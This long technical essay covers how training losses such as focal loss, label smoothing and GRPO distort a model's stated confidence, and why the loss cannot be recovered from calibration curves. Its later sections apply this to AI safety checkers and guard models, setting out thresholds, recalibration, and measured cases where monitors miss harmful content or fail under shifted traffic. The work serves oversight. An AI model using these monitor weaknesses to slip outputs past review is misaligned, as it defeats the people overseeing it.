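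Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern numerically. When the reports are spread evenly over the whole range, the two standard deviations are equal and the updates are nearly correct. The bias appears as the reports start to cluster and strengthens as they move toward an extreme. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, which fits this account. Bereket and Leskovec also saw a similar bias in the calculated updates for a squared-error reward and expected it for other strictly proper scores. The cancellation above supports that expectation when the spread is small.

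The standard deviation here depends on which option was right. In the previous section it didn't, so the same division changed only the speed of training.

Leaving out the division fixes the problem. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that a trainer can also use the proper score as an ordinary loss, with the same optimum and less variance than sampled rewards, if the outcomes are known in advance and the model doesn't need to reason in text first.

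Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so their results don't show how RLCR would behave with standard GRPO. The bias would probably return in part. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same divisor applies to both. But if η is 0.9, 43% of eight-sample groups contain only right answers. The rewards in such a group differ only because the stated confidences differ, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it greatly amplifies the push toward higher confidence. On very hard questions, groups with only wrong answers would push confidence toward 0 in the same way.

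## Can the pattern of distortion reveal the objective?

When GRPO divided rewards by their standard deviation, a strictly proper reward led to the same all-or-nothing reports as absolute error, so anyone who inferred the reward from those reports would have chosen the wrong one. The same problem arises with many other objectives, even though the best-known losses distort confidence in visibly different ways. Here are the reports that minimise five of these losses on a yes/no question.

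| True η | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Class weight, b = 0.9 | Power loss, α = 0.5 | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | any |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.973 | 0.941 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.75 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.93 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The differences are clearer in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). If we plot the reported log-odds against the true log-odds, a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Label smoothing stays near the diagonal in the middle, then flattens at a ceiling of 2.9, a probability of 0.95. Focal loss has no ceiling, but its tail is almost a straight line with a slope of only 0.37. Class weighting moves the whole diagonal up by a constant, here ln 9, or 2.2. The power loss gives a curve with twice the slope of the diagonal, and the linear loss gives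 a step.

Some of these patterns are easy to confuse if the test questions cover only part of the range. At η = 0.95, class weighting and the power loss give nearly the same report. At η = 0.2, class weighting gives 0.69 and the power loss gives 0.06, because class weighting pushes the report towards yes on every question, while the power loss exaggerates whichever answer is more likely. A reliability diagram that shows only the confidence in the chosen answer combines yes and no answers, which can hide this difference. Similarly, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and log loss followed by a temperature of 1.15 both give 0.77 at η = 0.8. They differ clearly only on near-certain answers. At η = 0.999, label smoothing gives 0.949 and the temperature gives 0.998.

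### Infinitely many losses share each pattern

Even a perfect measurement over the whole range can't identify the loss. Take any distortion map D that has a correction map C, and any strictly proper loss with penalty curves L₁ and L₀. Now build a new loss that corrects the report before scoring it, so that the penalty for reporting q is L₁(C(q)) if the answer is yes and L₀(C(q)) if it is no. The expected loss is

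η L₁(C(q)) + (1 − η) L₀(C(q)).

Because the original loss is strictly proper, this is lowest when C(q) = η and at no other report, which means q = D(η). The new loss therefore has exactly the distortion map D. The argument works for every strictly proper loss, and there is one for every positive weight function w, so infinitely many losses share the map. (Label smoothing has a ceiling, above which C gives no valid probability. We can complete the loss by giving any report above the ceiling the same penalties as the ceiling plus a little extra, and do the same below the floor.)

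The power loss with α = 0.5 is a convenient example because its correction map takes the square root of the odds. The table compares this power loss with two losses built this way, one from squared error and one from log loss. The last three columns give the expected loss when η = 0.8.

| Report q | Corrected report C(q) | Power loss | Squared error on C(q) | Log loss on C(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
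| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.178 | 0.544 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.163 | 0.507 |
| 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.351 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.98 | 0.875 | 0.360 | 0.166 | 0.523 |

All three losses are lowest at 0.941, and they also share a minimiser at every other η. A model that minimised any of them would therefore produce the same reliability diagram.

The slope of the expected loss shows what the diagram leaves out. For a loss built this way, it is

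(C(q) − η) w(C(q)) C′(q).

The weight function makes the slope steeper or shallower but doesn't move the point where it is zero. *Composite Binary Losses* reaches the same conclusion from the penalty curves. If any conversion makes a pair of differentiable curves proper, it is

C(q) = L₀′(q)/(L₀′(q) − L₁′(q)).

Multiplying both slopes by the same positive function of q leaves this fraction unchanged, so reports and outcomes can identify at most the correction map, not the weight function behind it. They identify even less for the linear loss, because absolute error, a reward for correctness alone, and every power loss with α ≥ 1 all produce the same step.

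Conversely, for any smooth reliability curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1, we can write down a loss for which that curve is ideal. Finding a loss that fits a model's curve is therefore not evidence that the model was trained with that loss, unless the analyst had a short list of candidates beforehand.

### Whether the weight function leaves other traces

The proof concerns models that reach the minimum. A model that falls short has to make some kind of error, and the weight function affects which errors cost least. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) studies this for forecasts of a quantity such as temperature or rainfall. Suppose a forecaster must choose between a distribution with twice the true variance and one with half of it. Log loss favours the wide forecast. Continuous ranked probability loss favours the narrow one, although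 it is also proper. (It adds up the squared errors on every question of the form "will the outcome be below x?")

For a normal distribution with a variance of 1, log loss penalises the narrow forecast more than the wide one, with an extra loss of 0.153 against 0.097. Continuous ranked probability loss penalises the wide forecast more, with an extra loss of 0.020 against 0.014. Overly cautious forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that a model was trained on log loss, if the analyst knew that the model had been unable to do better. In practice, the objective may have only a faint effect on the pattern of errors. When Tan and colleagues trained language models with rewards that penalised overstatement and understatement differently, the models' errors followed the penalties only loosely.

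In some simple models, the choice of loss affects little besides the scale of the scores. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker, 2016) considers models whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs x, trained to predict an outcome y with losses of the form Ψ(score) − y × score. These include log loss and least squares. If the inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, the weights that minimise any such loss are exactly proportional to the least-squares weights. At the minimum, the average of x times y must equal the average of x times Ψ′(score). For normal inputs, the second average is the covariance matrix times the weights, multiplied by a single number, and Ψ enters the equation only through that number.

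For other random inputs, Erdogdu and colleagues prove that the match is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Two such models trained with different losses would rank new cases almost identically and differ mainly in how spread out their scores are. Fitting a temperature also changes this spread, so the spread alone may not reveal which loss was used. The result covers only linear models, so a deep network might retain more information about its loss.

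### Other causes of the same curves

The proof compares one loss with another, but ordinary log loss can also produce most of these patterns if something else about the training or test changes.

| Pattern | A loss that produces it | Another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 0.95 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Log loss on labels of which annotators flipped 5% at random |
| Odds multiplied by 9 | Class weight, b = 0.9 | Log loss on balanced data, with a test set in which only 10% are yes |
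| Odds squared | Power loss, α = 0.5 | Overfitting that doubles the logits |
| Log-odds divided by about 2.7 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Log loss followed by a temperature of 2.7 |
| Certainty on every question | Linear loss | A proper reward with standard GRPO |

Except for focal loss, the ideal patterns match exactly. In an appendix, Autor and colleagues explain the case of balanced data using a formula that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. Suppose that half the X-rays in a training set show pneumonia but only 10% of those at a hospital do, and that pneumonia looks the same in both places. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9 at the hospital. A network perfectly calibrated on the training data will therefore give odds nine times too high at the hospital. Training on the hospital's own data with a class weight of 0.9 would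 produce the same odds.

Cubed error, exponential loss with its output passed through the ordinary sigmoid, the power loss with α = −1, and log loss followed by a temperature of 2 all produce odds equal to the square root of the true odds. An analyst who measured this distortion exactly still could not tell whether it came from a deliberately chosen loss, a misread output, or a setting changed after training.

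Komisarenko and Kull found that, for two classes, the best-fitting temperature scaling matches the focal correction to within 0.001, though the two are not identical. Suppose that, at some reported confidence, one explanation predicts that 80.0% of answers are right and the other predicts 80.1%. An analyst would need about 640,000 independent answers at that confidence to reduce the standard error to half of this difference. Even slight overfitting or a small shift in the questions would obscure the difference.

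Even a correctly recovered loss may not reveal what the engineer wanted. Autor and colleagues let a designer assign partial credit to each kind of mistake, such as calling a cat a dog, and weight a proper loss by these credits. The ideal report for each class is then proportional to the average credit for choosing it. If a right answer gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every wrong answer gets ε/K, the credit-weighted log loss is identical to label smoothing. The same formula could come from an engineer who thought wrong answers had some value or from one who wanted to limit overfitting.

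The effects of two causes can also cancel out, as those of overfitting and focal loss seem to have done in most of Mukhoti and colleagues' networks. A company that recalibrates its model before release can remove the pattern or introduce one unrelated to training.

### Inferring a human forecaster's loss

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for two decades. Published forecasts are often biased, and nobody knows what the forecasters were trying to minimise. A finance ministry, for example, may prefer to overestimate a deficit if underestimating it is politically worse. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) assume that the loss belongs to a family with a few unknown parameters, then estimate which parameters would make the observed forecasts rational. They apply the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of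 budget deficits.

In the simplest case, the loss grows in proportion to the error, with a penalty of τ per unit of underestimation and 1 − τ per unit of overestimation. The best forecast is then the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. Suppose the deficit was below the forecast in 28 of 40 years. The estimate of τ is 28/40, or 0.7, so underestimation seems to be penalized 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as overestimation.

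The answer depends heavily on the assumed family of losses. Suppose the forecasts were too high by 1 billion dollars on average in those 28 years, and too low by 3 billion on average in the other 12. If the loss instead grows with the square of the error, the ratio τ/(1 − τ) equals the total overestimation divided by the total underestimation, or 28/36, so τ is 0.44. An overestimate now seems about 1.3 times as bad as an underestimate of the same size. The same forecasts imply opposite preferences depending on which family the economist assumes.

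The estimates also assume that the forecaster was competent. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that standard tests of rationality have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one with an asymmetric loss. A ministry that misjudged the economy could also have forecast too high a figure 28 times out of 40. Similarly, a neural network's distorted confidence could come from overfitting rather than from its training loss.

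*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) describes a test of overidentifying restrictions, which can partly check whether the assumed loss is right. If it is, and the forecaster used all the available information, the share of outcomes below the forecast should be τ whatever was known at the time. Suppose the forecasts were too high 19 times in the 20 years that followed a recession and 9 times in the other 20. No single τ fits both groups, so either the assumed loss is wrong or the forecaster ignored the recession. An analyst can apply the same check to a model by comparing its reliability curves on different subjects, because a loss that acts only through the distortion map should bend them all in the same way.

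Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that economists shouldn't try to estimate a loss function at all, because forecasts and outcomes don't identify one. For any smooth, strictly convex function φ, the loss

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

is lowest on average when the forecast x is the mean of the outcome y. Squared error is just one member of this family. They propose to estimate only which summary of the distribution the forecaster reports, such as its mean or a particular quantile. Even this is possible only where the summaries differ, since the mean and the median of a symmetric distribution are the same number.

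When y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean of y is η, the probability of yes, and the slope of the expected loss is (x − η)φ″(x). This is the slope for a proper loss with weight function φ″, so the objection by Schmidt and colleagues and the earlier proof use the same fact.

Their own method lets the quantile τ depend on circumstances. They found that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth, and rainfall forecasts from the European weather centre's computer model, tended to exaggerate before extreme outcomes. A single τ could not have captured this. But a more flexible family also makes a wrong explanation harder to reject, because if τ can vary freely with the forecast, then for each forecast some value will fit the outcomes.

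### Comparisons that separate known candidates

Reports and outcomes can be much more informative when the list of possible losses is short. Suppose an analyst knows that a network was trained with some class weight and no other distortion. The correction map then gives η = 1 − b at a report of 0.5. Among X-rays scored 0.5, the share with pneumonia should be 50%, 10% or 1% for the three weights that Caplin and colleagues used, and a few hundred X-rays would be enough to tell these apart. The analyst still couldn't tell whether the engineer had weighted log loss or squared error.

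In Autor and colleagues' terms, this compares the network's actual objective with a "behavioral objective" estimated from its predictions and the outcomes. They suggest estimating it with a multi-class version of Platt scaling. For two classes, Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds, which reduces the evidence to a slope and an intercept. A class weight changes the intercept, while focal loss, overfitting and temperature all change the slope.

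Training an otherwise identical network with log loss can help separate the effects of overfitting from those of focal loss. Komisarenko and Kull trained 50-layer networks on three of the datasets that Mukhoti and colleagues had used, using a mostly similar procedure. The table shows the temperature each team fitted after training with log loss, and the ratio between that temperature and the one fitted after training with focal loss at γ = 3.

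| Dataset | Log-loss temperature, Mukhoti | Log-loss temperature, Komisarenko | Ratio, Mukhoti | Ratio, Komisarenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the same loss and nearly the same network led to quite different temperatures, so one can infer little about the loss from a temperature alone. The ratios are much closer, probably because both networks in a pair overfit to a similar degree. Using this comparison requires access to the training data and procedure, which an outsider with only the finished model lacks.

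Without a twin for comparison, networks trained with very different settings can need similar temperatures. In Komisarenko and Kull's experiments, a network trained with γ = 3 on CIFAR-100 needed a temperature of 0.91, and one trained with γ = 7 on Tiny-ImageNet needed 0.85. AdaFocal, a version of focal loss that adjusts γ during training, needed 1.63 on CIFAR-10, close to the 1.72 for log loss. Komisarenko and Kull also couldn't reproduce AdaFocal's published calibration, and suspect a small difference in settings such as the weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

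With three answer options instead of two, focal loss can be distinguished from temperature scaling. If a model trained with focal loss at γ = 2 reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true probabilities are 0.795, 0.162 and 0.044. A temperature chosen to give the same value for the top option gives 0.795, 0.187 and 0.019. The least likely option is therefore right more than twice as often under the focal loss explanation, and about a thousand questions with this report would usually be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

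Changing the number of classes doesn't always help identify the objective. The power loss is equivalent to a temperature for any number of classes, so changing that number can't distinguish the two. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 should give a confidence ceiling of 0.95 with two classes, 0.925 with four and 0.91 with ten, but random label errors spread evenly over the classes would lower the ceiling in the same way.

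A reliability curve on the training data should show the effect of the loss without the generalisation gap. Komisarenko and Kull argue that log loss leaves a network almost perfectly calibrated on this data, while focal loss makes it underconfident. The comparison works best if similar inputs occur with different labels. A large network that has memorised one label for every image can reach near-certainty under either loss, and the training curve then no longer distinguishes the two losses. Label smoothing is easier to recognise then, because its ceiling on confidence applies to memorised examples too.

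For language models, the most useful comparison may be with the reference model, a copy from before the last training stage. Suppose the objective was either a correctness reward with a penalty of β = 0.2 or DPO with β = 0.46. On the earlier exam question, where η = 0.8, both multiply the reference model's odds by about 20, so this question can't distinguish them. On questions where η = 0.95, the correctness reward multiplies the odds by e^((2η − 1)/β), or about 90, while DPO multiplies them by about 600. As η approaches 1, the multiplier levels off under the correctness reward but keeps growing under DPO. The test assumes that training reached the optimum, which reinforcement learning without a reference penalty never does.

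Experiments on people also get around the identification problem by changing the task. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study in which Körding and Wolpert varied the targets of a movement task to estimate the loss implicit in people's motor control. If an experimenter makes the distribution of possible outcomes lopsided, the mean and the median differ, and the point a person aims at gives information about their loss. A yes/no question has only one probability to vary, so adding options can be very useful.

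### Learning the traces from thousands of models

An analyst can train many models with known settings and let a classifier learn the differences, instead of deriving a trace for each candidate. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) trained 10,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the architecture, the optimiser and the training data. It discarded the weakest networks and added combinations of similar ones. It then showed 100 images to each of 5,000 networks and trained a second network, called a metamodel, to predict 12 attributes of a network from its outputs. The metamodel was tested on 1,000 other networks. These are some of the results, in percent.

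| What the metamodel received | Average over 12 attributes | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 34.9 | 33.3 |
| Only the chosen digit | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| All ten digits in order of probability | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| All ten probabilities | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| All ten outputs, on images designed for the purpose | 80.1 | 79.3 |

The chosen digits revealed almost nothing, but the less likely digits were very informative, even without their exact probabilities. This fits the three-option example above, where the least likely option gave the clearest evidence.

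The training loss was not among the 12 attributes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a metamodel could recognise it. The success with optimisers is encouraging because it suggests that training choices leave traces well beyond those in a reliability curve. But a metamodel for losses could confuse their traces with those of the optimiser, the amount of data and everything else that varies. To separate them, it would need examples in which the loss and these other factors vary independently, and it could still fail on a model unlike any in its training set.

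### Attempts to recover objectives from outputs

Several researchers have tried to infer goals from the behaviour of trained networks. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) tested whether the decisions of 200 image networks fit an economic model in which an agent values right answers but incurs a cost for learning. The networks fit the model only if none would gain by swapping one answer for another, or by taking on both what another network had learned and the cost of learning it.

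The networks passed, but the method returns a set of utility functions that explain the decisions equally well. Even a utility function that assigns every answer the same value satisfies the inequalities as printed, provided the learning costs are equal too, so passing means little by itself. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy put more weight on the margin by which the networks passed, which they report was large. They also predicted how accurate networks trained under other conditions would be, and their predictions were more than 94% accurate, but a prediction can be useful without identifying the true training loss.

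Recent work on language models mostly uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *IR³* (2026) compares a model trained on human feedback with the same model before that training. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, as in the earlier formula with a reference penalty. A separate network then learns a reward by picking out the trained model's response from several responses by the original model.

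The change in log-odds between two responses to the same prompt can be used to recover their difference in reward, but only relative to the penalty β. If the log-odds rise by 3, the difference in reward could be 0.6 with β = 0.2, or 3 with β = 1. Adding the same amount to every response's reward for a given prompt also leaves the log-odds unchanged. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) states that infinitely many can, and tries to narrow the choice by concentrating on examples that the model gets wrong. More informative examples may well improve the estimate, but no weighting of examples can distinguish between two rewards that lead to exactly the same outputs.

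These methods also assume the form of the training objective and estimate the reward inside it. They don't test whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Research on detecting training data also usually assumes that the type of training is known. *WildTrace* (2026) tests methods for detecting whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Its likelihood-based methods score the question and response together for supervised fine-tuning, the question and preferred response for DPO, and the question alone for reinforcement learning. An analyst must know the training stage before choosing what to score.

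*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a reason to think that the training stage itself might be detectable. The paper argues that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, leaves signals so different from those of reinforcement learning that entropy-based methods work for one and not the other. Nobody appears to have used this difference to test which objective a model was trained on. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment on identifying an undisclosed training loss from a model's calibration curve either.

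A model's internals could provide evidence that its probabilities don't. For instance, Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing almost erased information in the model's internal representations about how strongly different images of one class resembled other classes. A temperature applied after training can't do that, because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. An analyst who found this loss would have a reason to suspect label smoothing rather than later recalibration, though other training methods may have similar effects.

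Tools for examining a network's internals can introduce their own distortions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies DAS, a method that trains a direction in a network's internal state so that swapping the state along that direction changes the output. At the network's final readout, the effect of swapping the entire state is known exactly and serves as a reference. The effect of directions trained with log loss exceeded this reference in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where the training objective rewarded exceeding it. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times the reference, depending on the model.

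Further training hardly changed the result, and the excess often disappeared on test examples built differently from the training examples. When the initial directions were the same, the loss determined how large the effect became. An analyst who uses such a method to look for traces of a model's training loss may therefore be measuring the loss used to train the method instead.

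## When can an overseer treat a model's confidence as evidence?

An overseer needs to know a model's correction map, which can be identified from reports and outcomes even though the loss the model was trained on can't be. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and a second model, the checker, gives each one a probability of being safe. The overseer passes every output rated at least 0.95 and sends the rest to human reviewers. This threshold makes sense if an unsafe output does 20 times as much harm as a review costs and reviewers catch every unsafe output they see, because a review is then worth its cost whenever the chance that the output is unsafe is above 1 in 20.

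The table divides a day's outputs into four groups and gives the reports of three ideal checkers that differ only in their training loss.

| Outputs | True probability of being safe | Log loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Power loss, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.999999 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.9996 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
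| Sent to review | | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe outputs passed, on average | | 6.5 | 0 | 16.5 |

The focal checker reports 0.75 when the true probability of safety is 0.95, and it reports 0.95 only when the chance of harm is about 1 in 3,000. No output in the table is that safe, so the reviewers must read all 1,000, including 800 the overseer would have wanted to pass.

The power checker reports 0.95 when the true probability that an output is safe is 0.81, so about one in five outputs at the threshold is unsafe. It saves 100 reviews compared with the log-loss checker but lets through 10 more unsafe outputs, and preventing those 10 would be worth 200 reviews.

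An overseer who knows the correction maps can fix both problems by moving the threshold to 0.75 for the focal checker and 0.997 for the power checker. Both then send the same 200 outputs to review as the log-loss checker. Using the wrong map can be dangerous, because with the focal checker's threshold of 0.75, the power checker would pass outputs with a 37% chance of being unsafe.

### Ranking only needs the right order

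Suppose instead that the reviewers can review 200 outputs a day, and the overseer sends them the ones with the lowest reported probabilities. All three checkers pick the same 200, because each one's reported probability rises with the true probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that applying a strictly increasing map to the scores never changes the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

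The order is reliable only if all the reports went through the same map. If the overseer splits the outputs between the focal checker and the power checker and then merges the two lists, a focal report of 0.80 comes up for review before a power report of 0.95, even though the focal output has a 2% chance of being unsafe and the power output has a 19% chance. The same can happen with a single checker if its map differs from one subject to another. Training can also damage the order itself, as label smoothing did on ImageNet.

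### Combining evidence needs the true odds

Suppose a code scanner raises an alarm ten times as often on unsafe outputs as on safe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. By Bayes' rule, an alarm divides the odds that an output is safe by 10. For an output whose true probability of being safe is 0.95, the odds fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and the probability falls to 0.66.

The power checker gives this output a 0.997 probability of being safe, or odds of 361 to 1. After the alarm, the overseer calculates odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97, and passes an output that has a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. With the focal checker, the overseer starts from odds of 3 to 1 and ends with a probability of 0.23, so the output looks much worse than it is.

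Combining evidence can also put outputs in the wrong order. If a second output has a true probability of 0.8 and nobody has scanned it, the overseer has only the power checker's report of 0.94. The second output then looks less safe than the first, which is at 0.97, although it is safer. The overseer therefore needs the correction map before combining evidence, even if the only goal is to decide what to review first.

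Even correct probabilities are not enough if an overseer's sources make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini and committees of three people on safety-related questions. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and a committee's. A second AI checker may therefore add less new evidence than its confidence suggests.

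### A flat map leaves little to use

A checker that minimises linear loss reports 1 for every output in the table, because each is more likely to be safe than not. All 1,000 pass, including 56.5 unsafe ones on average. The overseer could learn from labelled cases that about 94% of the outputs reported at 1 are safe, but no threshold or correction could separate the 0.999 group from the 0.6 group.

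Some real monitors come close to this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards, which are models that classify content as harmful or harmless. One guard reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were pinned at 0 or 1. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. The other guard, which outputs only a label, had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

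Stated confidence can also be nearly constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. An overseer of such a model needs another signal from it, such as how often its answers agree across repeated samples.

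### How well calibrated are monitors?

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The general-purpose models chose between two letters, one to flag the item and one to pass it, and Hu used the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. The last column gives the error rate that remains after people take over the half of the items on which the model is least confident.

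| Model | ECE | Harmful items missed | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but an overseer would be much better off with Qwen. Handing over half the items cuts Qwen's error rate by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo also misses more than half of the harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite problem. It flags 85% of the harmless items and has an ECE of 0.368.

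The dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models on benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guards' known training data, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205. But two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, respectively.

About half of the benchmark items are harmful, so the model's reports should be adjusted for the share of harmful items in deployment, just as they would be for an X-ray network trained on balanced data. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful and it otherwise resembles the benchmark, a 50% report that was accurate on the benchmark should be lowered to 1%.

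ECE can also miss a few extremely confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured several guards on seven held-out benchmarks. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 4 had similar ECEs (11.9% and 12.7%) and similar squared errors (0.119 and 0.127), but their average log losses were 0.40 and 1.69. A guard that always reported 0.5 would score 0.69. Llama Guard 4 must therefore make some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, which log loss penalises much more heavily than squared error does. An overseer whose threshold is close to 0 or 1 should check log loss as well as ECE.

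### Stated confidence, token probability and probes

Hu also asked the six general-purpose models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated number was better calibrated than the token probability (for Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE was 0.086 instead of 0.195), but the token probability was better at ranking errors. An overseer with labelled cases can recalibrate the token probability and keep its better ranking, while one without labels might prefer the stated number for setting a threshold.

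This comparison may not hold for other prompts. When Kim and Kang changed only the text before a fixed answer, it changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. They also asked models to state their confidence in answers the researchers supplied, which is closer to a checker's job. The stated confidence barely differed between right answers and plausible wrong ones, changed with how a right answer was written, and was higher for the models' own wrong answers.

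Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models by squared error. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

A model's internal activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in the activations, nearly at right angles to the direction associated with stated confidence.

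Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used internal activations to estimate the confidence of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula, to predict from the activations whether the judge's verdict was right. They used squared error, a proper loss, and applied it directly to correctness. The table below gives the ECEs for a judge based on Llama 70B. They trained the probe on other examples from the collection in the first column, and the last two columns are new benchmarks.

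| Signal | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was by far the best on familiar data and still the best on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, it was too cautious. The judge's high stated confidence, which had been too high on the harder benchmarks, happened to fit this easy one. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports overconfident judges in its tests of 14 models on JudgeBench.

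### Recalibrating on labelled cases

An overseer who doesn't know the training loss can estimate the correction map from outcomes. People label a sample of outputs as safe or unsafe, and an analyst fits a curve from the reported probability to the share that is safe. If 81 of 100 outputs with reported probabilities near 0.95 are safe, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.81. The curve corrects for the combined effect of the loss, overfitting and the prompt, so the analyst doesn't have to separate them.

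In Hu's tests, fitting a single temperature on half the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. The models' decisions and rankings didn't change, so OLMo still missed just as much harmful content.

More flexible curves can fit more complicated distortions but need more labels. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, compared methods on an image classifier with 1,000 classes and an initial ECE of 12.8%. With 5,000 labels, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 2.8%, and their method, which learns one rising curve for all the classes, reduced it to 0.4%. With 500 labels, a method that fits a separate scale and offset for each class raised the ECE to 43.4%, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function for each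 class, raised it to 33.5%. A checker with two classes needs far fewer labels, but an overseer who fits a separate curve for every kind of output could still have too few labels for each one.

People must also label some outputs that pass. If they label only what the overseer sends to review, they can't learn how often the checker is wrong above the threshold. In the opening example, a random sample of 100 passed outputs would contain no unsafe ones 44% of the time with the log-loss checker and 16% of the time with the power checker, so one such sample may not reveal which checker is in use. Sampling near the threshold is more efficient, because among 100 outputs with reports close to 0.95, about 5 would be unsafe with the log-loss checker and about 19 with the power checker.

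Measuring very rare failures takes many labels under any sampling plan. If 300 labelled outputs contain no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labelled outputs without a failure. Local validation can therefore support a confidence threshold of 0.95 much more easily than one of 0.9999.

### When the map changes

A threshold set on one source of traffic can produce more false alarms on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from one collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection.

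Afrin and Shihab prove with a simple example that unlabelled outputs from the new setting can't fix this without further assumptions. Suppose all the new outputs look identical to the checker, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are safe. Any recalibration method that uses only these outputs must give the same probability of safety in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

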